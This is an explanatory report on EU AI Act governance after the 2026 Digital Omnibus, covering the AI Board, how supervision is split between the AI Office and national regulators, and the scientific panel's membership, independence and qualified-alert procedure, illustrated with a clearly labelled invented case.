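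The Board meets about four times a year, so a chair who served for six months led about two meetings. An elected chair can expect to lead about eight, which gives them enough time to learn the subject and check whether the AI Office has done what it promised. The chair will also no longer automatically come from the government leading the Council's negotiations, which may concern the AI Act itself. But under the old rules, the chair could do little alone beyond requesting meetings, helping to set the agenda and overseeing the minutes. Unless the new rules add powers, the longer term will mainly give the chair more experience.

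### Should the governments have more say?

The case for a weak Board is that binding votes would invite bargaining. A government might protect a developer based in its own country, or trade its vote on an American model for support on an unrelated matter. A foreign government could also put pressure on a few states until a measure lost its majority. The Commission can come under such pressure too, since a fine needs the agreement of a College with one member from each state. But Commissioners may not take instructions from their governments, whereas Board members represent theirs.

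Governments can object that they bear the consequences. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, national authorities have to deal with the damage, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, AI systems have already attacked European IT systems in 2026. But the Commission decides whether to investigate the model behind an attack. If it withdraws a model from the market, companies in all 27 countries may lose a model that their own products are built on.

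Claudio Novelli and four co-authors accept that the Board gives states representation and some independence from the EU institutions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act* (2024). But they criticise a different weakness, the Board's lack of power to correct national regulators. A government could interpret the Act's limits on facial recognition very loosely, and the other states could not overrule it through the Board. This criticism supports giving the Board more power over its own members, but not a veto over the Commission.

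The case for a weak Board seems stronger for model evaluations, because an evaluation only gathers evidence and any delay helps the provider. Many governments would also struggle to judge a technical dispute about a model. In March 2025, Board members reported difficulty finding technical experts. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline that August, 13 states had not announced which authorities would enforce the Act.

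The governments' objection is stronger when the Commission wants to withdraw a model from the market. The Act requires the Commission to consult them before testing a model, but Article 93 does not require this before a withdrawal. Parliament and the Council could add that duty, with an exception for emergencies, without giving any government a veto.

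## How is supervision split between the AI Office and national regulators?

National governments have little say over general-purpose models, but their regulators supervise most of the products built on them. The main exception is a product made by the model's developer. If a company offers a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. A national regulator would supervise a hiring tool that another company built on the same model. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also supervised AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

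### The line drawn in 2024

The 2024 Act made the Commission responsible for supervising models and left supervision of most systems to the member states, each of which must designate at least one market surveillance authority. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, these authorities investigate breaches and handle complaints and incident reports. The 14 states whose plans the study examined relied mostly on existing bodies, including data protection authorities.

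Models and systems are hard to supervise separately, because much of a product's behaviour comes from the model inside it. If a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the cause may be the toolmaker's instructions or the model itself. When governments asked what they could test in their regulatory sandboxes, the European Commission answered in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) that a national sandbox may test how a model behaves as part of a system, but may not assess whether the model complies with the Act's rules for models.

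Article 75 of the Act deals with this overlap. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the original version let the AI Office supervise a system, with all the powers of a market surveillance authority, if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. But it did not explicitly remove national regulators' powers over such systems, so both could have claimed authority over the same chatbot.

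Two other parts of Article 75 are unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 75* shows. One concerns general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as an office assistant that could also sort job applications. If a national regulator has good reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must evaluate the system with the AI Office and inform the AI Board.

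The other helps a national regulator that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. If the regulator has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office must respond within 30 days but provides only what it considers relevant, so a regulator that suspects that the model is causing the problem depends on the Office's judgment.

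### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for systems that run on their provider's own model. This also applies when the model and the system have different developers within the same undertaking, roughly a single corporate group. Otherwise a company might have avoided the AI Office's supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

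The AI Office now also has exclusive authority to supervise AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. These platforms and search engines have more than 45 million EU users, and the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) make the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act the first step in assessing such AI systems. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

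National regulators keep four kinds of system, even if the provider developed the model too:

- systems related to products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges research the law.

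The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is narrow. Article 75 covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so a police force needs the exception only if it has developed its own general-purpose model. A large bank might do that, but few police forces would. If an American company sells the police a tool built on the company's own model, the AI Office apparently supervises the company, while a national regulator supervises the police as users. The text also ties the exception to Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions, so it is debatable how far the exception covers the police, if at all.

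By contrast, the exceptions for infrastructure and justice depend on what a system is for, so they apply to private developers as well. The exception for justice does not cover systems meant to influence elections, although the Act lists both under the same heading. None of the four exceptions applies to AI built into a very large platform or search engine.

Deployers, the Act's term for customers that use a system in their work, remain under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's corporate group. So the AI Office checks whether a chatbot's developer built it lawfully, and a national regulator checks whether an employer uses it lawfully.

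The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Articles 91 to 93 give it no comparable right to enter a model provider's offices, and Article 101 provides only for fines.

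The Office can therefore inspect a company because of its chatbot, but not because of the model behind it. It may use what it finds only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which appears to include the rules on models. A company would probably object if the Office used a chatbot inspection to collect evidence about the model, since the Act gives the Office no direct power to inspect models.

National regulators must help the Office with these investigations, and they can ask it to start one. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons for suspecting a breach. The Office must tell the regulator within four months whether it will act, and must explain any refusal, but the regulator cannot take over the case.

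Before the Office restricts or withdraws a system such as a chatbot, it must notify the regulator of each market affected. This gives governments a small safeguard that they lack for models under Article 93. However, notification does not let them stop the decision, and the Office has to consult national authorities only "where appropriate".

### What governments agreed to hand over

The Commission proposed most of this shift in November 2025. At a meeting with governments in December, it estimated that the work would require 53 full-time posts at the AI Office or 117 across national authorities (European Commission, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025). The estimate comes from the institution that wanted the new powers, but some saving is likely because several countries would otherwise have to study the same chatbot. Christoph, however, warned that the new tasks would worsen the Office's shortage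 of resources.

Governments also asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The Act requires national regulators to exercise their powers independently. The Commission replied that the Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the same requirements would not apply. That may be right in law, but it does little to address the concern, because the amendment moves supervision of some companies from a regulator that must be independent to a department of the EU's executive.

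By late January 2026, Italy, Germany and other governments were pushing to limit the Commission's new powers, clarify who was responsible for what and exempt sensitive areas, according to *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, had already prepared a compromise. Its January draft, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), left AI in critical infrastructure to national regulators. It also included the Office's investigative powers in the Act itself, whereas the Commission had wanted to specify them later in an implementing act.

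That did not satisfy the governments. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that they sent back 226 pages of comments on the whole amendment and increasingly want to regain control of its most sensitive parts.

The February draft left national regulators to supervise deployers, except where the deployer was also the provider. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the draft also gave national regulators a larger role in decisions affecting their markets, and would have let the AI Office hand them cases of particular national interest or sensitivity.

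The same draft, from February, merely allowed the AI Office to open an investigation, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports. The January text had still required the Office to open proceedings if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The final Article 75a keeps the February wording, under which the Office "may" start an investigation.

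This change may not have helped the governments. It doesn't let them stop an investigation, because the Office decides whether to open one. It also makes it harder for them to force one. If the duty had remained, a government could have argued before the Court of Justice that the Office was unlawfully ignoring a suspected breach. Now the Office can answer that it has a choice, although it must still give its reasons if a national regulator has asked it to act.

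In March Cyprus extended the exceptions to law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions. The explanatory note, another Council of the EU document titled *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), also required national regulators to help whenever the Office needed access to a public authority's data or AI system, and mentioned future rules for cases where a national regulator objected to the Office's actions.

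The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Szczepanski's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) had reported in February that Parliament also had doubts about centralising supervision. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes between the deal and the final text as mainly technical.

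The governments got the exceptions they wanted, but not the procedure for objections or the option of passing sensitive cases to national regulators. The Office can ask a national regulator to investigate on its behalf, but the Office keeps control of the case.

According to the recitals, product safety and finance are exceptions because they already have specialised supervision. For police, borders and courts, governments probably also wanted to keep the Commission out of the state's own work. They were much more willing to give up supervision of chatbots and large platforms, most of which belong to foreign companies that a small national regulator would struggle to investigate.

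Some governments were also behind with their preparations. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland asked the Council to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline for settling national supervisory structures, or alternatively a pause before the Commission began legal proceedings against states that had missed it. So Germany was resisting a transfer of power to the AI Office while seeking more time to organise supervision at home.

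### A chatbot and a hiring tool

Suppose an American company develops a general-purpose model and offers a chatbot that runs on it. A Spanish company pays to use the same model in a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to employers.

| | The American company's chatbot | The Spanish company's hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the model? | AI Office | AI Office |
| Who supervises the developer of the product? | AI Office | National regulator |
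| Who supervises an employer that uses the product? | National regulator | National regulator |
| How does the product's supervisor get information about the model? | It asks the American company | If its own efforts fail, it asks the AI Office |

If the hiring tool disadvantages women, the Spanish regulator can order the Spanish company to correct the tool or take it off the market, but it cannot order the American company to change the model. For problems with the model, both the regulator and the Spanish company have to turn to the Commission.

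Supervision would move to the AI Office if the American company bought the Spanish one, because the model and the tool would then come from the same corporate group. The same would happen if the Spanish company's tool became part of a job-search platform that the Commission had designated as very large. The AI Office would also supervise any hiring tool the American company developed itself, since recruitment is not among the exceptions. A company's choice of supplier, or a takeover, can therefore change its supervisor even if the tool stays the same.

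The AI Office's exclusive competence has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Commission told governments in December 2025 that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. On that reading, the Spanish regulator cannot yet use the 30-day procedure to get information about the model, because the procedure covers only investigations of high-risk systems. Until December 2027, the regulator can enforce the Act's bans and transparency duties against the hiring tool, but not the requirements for high-risk systems.

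## Who sits on the scientific panel, and how independent is it?

The scientific panel has 60 members, most of them academics. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 from more than 1,000 applicants, as Michely (2026) reports in *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office*. Members may not work for AI providers or take instructions from anyone. But they depend on the Commission, which selects them, can dismiss them and pays them only for work the AI Office requests.

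### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission chooses the panel's members under Article 68 of the Act. It opened applications on 16 June 2025 and asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Applicants also had to prove expertise in at least one of eight fields listed in the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The fields include testing models, measuring the computation used in training, cyberattacks, and models that deceive people or escape control.

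The Commission can renew the members' two-year terms any number of times. Suitable applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to fill vacancies.

The European Commission's implementing regulation also sets quotas by nationality. Each EU country should have between one and three nationals on the panel, and so should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area but not to the EU. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or at least 48 on a panel of 60.

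The European Commission's published list meets the rule with one seat to spare. Eleven members come from outside the EU and the EEA: two each from Britain, Canada and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Each of the 27 member states has at least one national on the panel. Liechtenstein has none, which the regulation permits if no suitable candidate applied.

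The quotas are based on members' nationality, not where they work. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, counts towards Ireland's quota but works at a research centre in Cambridge, England. According to the University of Cambridge, two more members work at the same centre and another two used to. Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

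Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the negotiations over the Act, criticised the quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), while the Commission was still choosing the panel. He writes that governments used their vote on the implementing regulation to push the quotas through. He doubts that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus each have an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to use the exception for countries without a suitable candidate. He thinks earlier European expert groups had too many generalists. For this one he wanted people who had tested models while working outside the leading companies, and members in their twenties and thirties who would do the actual work.

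The Commission took only some of this advice. It appointed at least one national of every member state, including Malta and Cyprus, but it also appointed Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for the leading developers. The minimum of one per country accounts for only 29 of the 60 seats, so the Commission had a fairly free choice for the other 31.

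The maximum of three experts per country may have kept more expertise off the panel than the minimum did. Seven countries, including France and Germany, reached the maximum. The Commission may have had to turn down a fourth German who knew more about these models than the best candidate from a smaller country.

### Independence from AI companies

Article 10 of the regulation bars members from being employed by a provider or having a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reports that the Commission significantly changed the conflict-of-interest rules between an earlier draft and the final text.

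The final wording seems to allow a contract with a provider if it doesn't affect independence. But the Commission's call for applications left out that condition and ruled out any "contractual relationship" with a provider. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the Commission presumably applied it more loosely.

"Provider" is a broad term, since it also covers organisations that offer AI systems. A university that builds a chatbot for its students may be a provider, which would make its professors employees of a provider. The longer wording in the regulation probably protects them, since their judgment of an American company's model hardly depends on the university's chatbot.

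The ban on jobs and contracts does not cover past ones, so someone who left OpenAI the month before applying could join the panel. But the Commission's rules for choosing outside model testers do take recent contracts into account.

Every member has to declare any jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, including funding for their institution. Members also have to declare patents, public positions, the interests of close relatives, and current investments of more than €10,000 in a single company with an interest in the panel's work. The Commission publishes the declarations, but it asks search engines not to show them, so people have to look for them on its website.

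Commission departments decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings or abstaining when the panel votes on a particular company.

Hobbhahn is a difficult case for these rules. He heads Apollo Research, which tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release and does joint research with AI companies, according to the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He works for Apollo, not for those three companies, and a contract for such tests would normally be with Apollo. So on a literal reading of the rules he counts as independent, although the form requires him to declare his job at Apollo and any support it has received from AI companies.

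Apollo also builds a product that monitors coding agents. If that product counts as an AI system under the Act and Apollo offers it in the EU, Apollo is a provider. Its chief executive could then sit on the panel only if his job could not affect his independence. The Commission appointed him, so it evidently saw no obstacle.

A testing company needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, which gives it a reason not to antagonise them. But it also gains business if the EU demands more outside testing, and the panel advises the AI Office on how to test models. If the panel were considering a warning about a model that Apollo had tested, Hobbhahn would partly be judging his own company's work. He would also be one of the few members who had worked with the model before its release.

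The Commission could let him answer questions but not vote. But a qualified alert needs a majority of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If several members had to abstain because their employers had tested the model, the panel could find it hard to issue an alert.

The AI Office is working on a more precise way to assess the companies that test AI models. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, the Office would score outside evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The same scores would help in judging panel members who work for such companies. On the declaration form, members state who has funded their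 institution, but not what share of its income came from those funders.

Some critics would not have allowed such ties. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) told the Commission that it had to eliminate conflicts of interest, not "manage" them. ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It thought Europe still had enough experts without conflicts, and suggested considering those with conflicts for the Advisory Forum. Zenner disagrees. He thinks the best people in the field often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

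Zenner's standard is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires every expert to be independent, not just the group as a whole. But ICCL's standard would probably have excluded most people who have tested an unreleased model, and the panel seems better off including them when it gives general advice on testing methods. ICCL has a stronger case when the panel warns about a particular company, because the company could use one member's ties to challenge whatever the Commission did next. ICCL cites *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), a medicines case that a company won on the ground that the experts involved were not objectively impartial. The Commission could reply that the panel only issues the warning and that the Commission's own staff then gather the evidence, but no court has considered that argument under the AI Act.

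### Independence from the Commission

The Act forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. But the Commission has some influence over almost everything the panel needs for its work. It also provides the secretariat, through the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

| Subject | What the panel does | What the Commission does |
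|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nothing | Selects members, renews their terms and can dismiss them |
| Chair and vice-chair | Recommends two of its members by majority vote | Appoints them |
| Rules of procedure | Adopts them by majority vote | Proposes them and has to agree to them |
| Staffing of a task | The chair gives advice | Can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors |
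| Requests for help from national regulators | Supplies the experts | Decides within two weeks whether the request is justified |
| Qualified alerts | Can prepare and issue them without being asked | Decides whether to act on them |

The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and by November 2026 Uuk was using those titles for them. The regulation does not require the Commission to accept the panel's recommendation, but a refusal would be hard to explain in public.

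Dismissing a member for an unwelcome opinion would be difficult. The regulation allows membership to end if a member resigns, loses their independence or breaks the rules on confidentiality. In its call for applications, the Commission also allowed for dismissing members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". That ground is vague enough to misuse, but a dismissed member could object that it isn't in the regulation.

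The Commission could more easily let a member's two-year term end without renewing it, and the regulation does not require a reason for non-renewal. Members who want a second term therefore have some incentive not to annoy the AI Office. The incentive is probably weak, because most members have other jobs and would lose little income if they lost the seat.

The main protection for the panel's independence is Article 7 of the regulation, which lets members start preparing an alert or other work "at any time" on their own initiative, without the Commission's permission. If at least three members want a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one, and the secretariat must publish its conclusions.

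The Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are reimbursed only for travel and other expenses. They may also struggle to get evidence, because only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can ask the AI Office to obtain a provider's documents, and the Office can refuse. A few members can write an alert without help if a company has published a worrying test result, but they need the Commission's cooperation if the evidence is in the company's files.

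### Ten months without a panel

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year from August 2025, when providers would have duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The Commission believed the AI Office could act on alerts even with few formal powers. Bertuzzi described the plan as key to encouraging companies to adopt the voluntary code of practice.

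The panel existed for only the last two months of the year that began in early August 2025. Applications closed on 14 September, six weeks into that year, and the Commission took another eight and a half months to appoint the members.

The Commission had to sort more than 1,000 applications and balance nationality, gender and expertise. But that probably does not fully explain the delay, because the Advisory Forum, which has no national quotas, was just as late. Civil society groups also complained that the AI Office had told them too little about the forum's timetable, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

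For the first ten months after the providers' duties took effect, nobody could send the Commission a qualified alert. The Commission could not yet have fined a provider over an alert, but it could have raised the warning in its regular talks with the company. The delay also left the panel's members only two months to organise themselves before enforcement began. They first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

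The members' terms run until mid-2028. The first selection took almost a year from the opening of applications. If the next one takes as long, the Commission will have to open applications by about June 2027, unless it renews the current members.

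## How does a qualified alert work, and must the AI Office act on it?

A qualified alert is the scientific panel's formal warning about a model. The panel can send one without the Commission's permission if 31 of its 60 members vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It may decide not to, and the rules on alerts do not expressly require it to tell the panel why.

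### What the panel can warn about

The European Commission's text of Article 90 allows the panel to issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

The panel could use the first ground if tests showed that a model helps attackers break into software that runs water plants in several countries. A general worry that models are getting better at hacking would not be enough, because the risk has to be concrete and come from a particular model.

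The second ground covers models that belong in the stricter class but are not yet in it. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold, and the model performs as well as the most advanced ones. The company might not notify the Commission, and the AI Office might not notice the model. The Act's *Recital 113*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that alerts should supplement the Office's own monitoring by making it aware of such models.

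"Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, since the panel does not have to prove that the risk exists or that the provider has broken a rule. But it must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact point at the provider. Members can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they have gathered themselves. Neither Article 90 nor the European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel gives the provider a right to comment before the panel votes.

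### From an alert to designation

An alert alone cannot move a model into the stricter class. Under Article 51, the European Commission must first decide, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already covered. For the model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, the panel could point to the model's test results and number of users. If the Commission agreed, the provider would take on the extra duties in Article 55.

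If a provider fails to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the 10^25 threshold, the Commission can designate the model as soon as it learns of it, possibly from an alert.

The drafters seem to have mixed up the two grounds for an alert. In the European Commission's text, Article 52 allows designation after an alert under Article 90(1)(a), the ground for concrete risks. One would expect it to cite point (b), the ground for models that meet the Article 51 conditions. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the reference.

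A provider could therefore argue that an alert under point (b) cannot lead to designation. It would probably lose, because Article 51 mentions alerts without distinguishing between the grounds. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, so it could adopt the panel's reasons.

### An invented alert from start to finish

The European Commission's report on the panel's November 2026 meeting mentions no alert, so the following case is invented.

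On 1 March 2027, four panel members read published tests of a new model that is already in the stricter class. In the tests, the model broke into control software that water companies in nine member states use. The four decide to prepare an alert on their own initiative.

On 5 April, 31 panel members vote for the alert, 14 vote against it and 15 do not vote. The alert passes with exactly the number of votes it needs, which is a majority of all 60 members, not just of those who vote. With 30 votes in favour it would have failed, even though supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Since 11 members come from outside the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA), at least 20 of the 31 votes must come from nationals of EU or EEA countries.

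The Commission's 2024 draft required a qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this threshold unnecessarily high for a warning that does not automatically lead to designation, and the final regulation requires only a simple majority. If the panel had needed a two-thirds majority, a common form of qualified majority, the four members would have needed 40 votes.

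The 15 members who did not vote might count differently under the panel's rules of procedure. The regulation requires those rules to cover voting by silence, in which members who do not reply normally count as agreeing. Using that method for alerts would be unwise, since a provider could point out that most of the members counted in the majority had never responded. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention any rules of procedure.

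On 8 April the panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The panel can also use the interface to correct, modify or withdraw an alert. The Office now has two weeks, until 22 April.

On 19 April the Office asks which version of the control software the testers attacked. Under Article 19 of the regulation, the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers, and the two weeks run from receipt of a complete alert. The panel answers on 26 April, so the Office appears to have until 10 May, 18 days later than the original deadline. The regulation does not limit the number of questions or specify what happens if the Office misses the deadline.

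If the Office decided against using its powers, it would close the alert. In this case it decides on 6 May to demand the provider's test records. It informs the AI Board, and the Commission then sends the provider a request for information under Article 91. After consulting the chair, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. The secretariat does not have to choose any of the four members who wrote the alert.

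The two weeks cover only this first decision. The provider still has to answer, and the Office may then want to test the model. Article 92, in the European Commission's text, limits investigations of systemic risk to models in the stricter class, so the Commission would have to designate any other model as belonging to that class before investigating it.

### Getting documents from a provider

Article 91, in the European Commission's text of the Act, lets the scientific panel ask the Commission to demand evidence about a model from the company's files.

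Only an appointed rapporteur can request the information, and the 2025 regulation also requires at least a third of the panel, 20 of the 60 members, to authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that they are asking for no more than they need, in amount, detail and kind.

The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) had criticised the draft for setting no deadline for the panel's requests. If the Office refuses a request as unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the Board on the requests and its decisions. Even if the Office considers a request justified, the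 regulation provides only that it "may" prepare a demand to the provider.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors can see what the provider sends. The rapporteur must first promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

Because of these limits, if an alert depends on a company's internal tests, 57 members may have to vote on evidence that only three have read. The promise about purpose could also hinder an alert. If a rapporteur obtains documents to help design a test and finds signs of a serious danger in them, the rapporteur apparently could not use them for an alert without making a new request. The AI Office has the same documents and could act on them itself, but only if its staff notice the danger too.

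### Can members ask for documents without a rapporteur?

Members who start an alert on their own initiative might not have an appointed rapporteur. Without one, they cannot request or see a provider's documents, on a literal reading of Articles 15 and 17 of the regulation.

The members could argue that the Act gives them more. Article 91 gives the right to "the scientific panel" without mentioning a rapporteur, and the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to take away a right the Act grants. They could also cite Recital 163, which mentions equipping the panel with the information it needs.

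The Commission could answer that its regulation only sets out how the right is used, and that somebody has to be responsible for a company's secrets. That seems reasonable if members can get a rapporteur when they need one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), Article 68(3) lists alerts among the panel's tasks, and the Commission can appoint a rapporteur for any of those tasks. So the four members could ask the Commission to appoint one of them as rapporteur.

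However, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur but does not have to. If it declined, the members could not submit a request, and the AI Office would never have to give reasons for refusing one. The members' argument from the Act would then be much stronger.

Article 91 makes the question harder to settle because it refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, that paragraph sets the conditions for selecting experts. The Commission's regulation refers instead to Article 68(3), which sets out the tasks.

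The members may not need this route, because they can send an alert based on public evidence and urge the Office to demand the documents itself. An alert may also widen what the Commission can ask for. Normally, the Commission can demand information beyond a provider's existing documentation only to check whether the provider complies with the Act. After an alert, Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers to assess "the matter", which could be a danger from a model whose provider has broken no rule.

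### Must the AI Office act?

The AI Office must evaluate every qualified alert, but it can then close the alert without investigating. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and Article 19 of the regulation requires the Office to evaluate the alert and decide whether to use them. Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but this does not make an investigation mandatory, because recitals explain a law and cannot add duties that its articles leave out.

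The regulation also requires the Office to close the alert if it does not launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93. A structured dialogue might count as such a measure, since Article 91 provides for one before a request for information. The informal compliance talks that the Office prefers are not in those articles, so if it wanted only to raise the warning in those talks, it would apparently have to close the alert first.

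The regulation treats a closed alert quite differently from a refused request for documents:

| | Qualified alert | Request for a provider's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prepare it? | Any members | An appointed rapporteur |
| Support needed on a panel of 60 | 31 members | 20 members |
| AI Office's deadline | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Must the Office give reasons if it declines? | Not expressly | Yes, if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate |
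| When does the Office inform the Board? | Before it launches a measure | In regular reports, which cover refusals too |

Oddly, the duty to give reasons applies to the less important decision. The panel would learn why it could not see a company's test records, but not necessarily why the Office saw no need to act on a warning about attacks on water plants.

Others who turn to the Office have clearer rights than the panel. A national regulator gets reasons if the Office refuses its request for help from the panel. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation on proceedings, a firm that complains has the right to give its views before the Commission closes a case, but the panel does not. The EU's general rules on giving reasons might fill the gap, but it is uncertain whether they protect an advisory body.

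The Board may not hear about a closed alert either, because the Office only has to inform it before launching measures. A government could argue that the Board can't do its job of advising on alerts unless it learns of every one, including those the Office wants to close.

The regulation gives the panel no appeal, but it does not stop members from voting on a second alert, for example if new evidence appears.

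### Must anyone publish an alert?

The secretariat probably does not have to publish qualified alerts. Article 12 of the 2025 regulation does not mention them. It requires the secretariat to publish the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides in carrying out its tasks, unless this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

One can argue that an alert is a kind of opinion. It contains the panel's reasoned view of a model, alerting the Office is one of the panel's tasks, and Article 12 begins with a general duty of transparency.

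The drafting history suggests the opposite. The European actuaries' association AAE (2024) quoted the draft regulation as referring to "recommendations, opinions, or qualified alerts", so the Commission evidently regarded alerts as separate documents. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to add alerts, stripped of details that would identify the model or the provider, to the list in Article 12, but the final list does not include them.

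The company concerned may never see the alert either. Its right of access to the case file does not cover the panel's correspondence, which could include an alert sent to the Office. The Commission may disclose the alert if necessary to prove an infringement.

### Is this restraint justified?

There are good reasons not to make the Office act on every alert. The panel votes on a suspicion, often without hearing from the provider. If 31 votes forced an investigation, the panel's members would effectively decide how the Office uses its small staff, but the Commission would have to defend the result in court.

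Publishing alerts could also do harm. A warning about water plants might help attackers, and customers might drop a model before anyone checked whether the panel was right. The Commission cites an alert's "possible implications" for a provider as a reason for requiring a majority vote.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wants a sharper separation between warning and investigating. Its comments on a draft of the 2026 regulation, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), object to the Commission's power to appoint panel members directly as model testers. The association doubts that panel members would be impartial, because the panel's job includes raising alarms. It asked for an open procurement process instead.

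The Commission kept the power to appoint panel members as testers. Under its 2025 regulation, it must first consider whether the testing would affect the member's work on the panel, but it does not expressly have to consider whether someone who voted for an alert can test the same model with an open mind. The provider can object to a tester on this ground, but it would need very strong proof. Excluding everyone who voted for the alert would remove at least 31 of the 60 members, quite possibly including those who know the risk best. The Commission could instead exclude only the few who wrote the alert.

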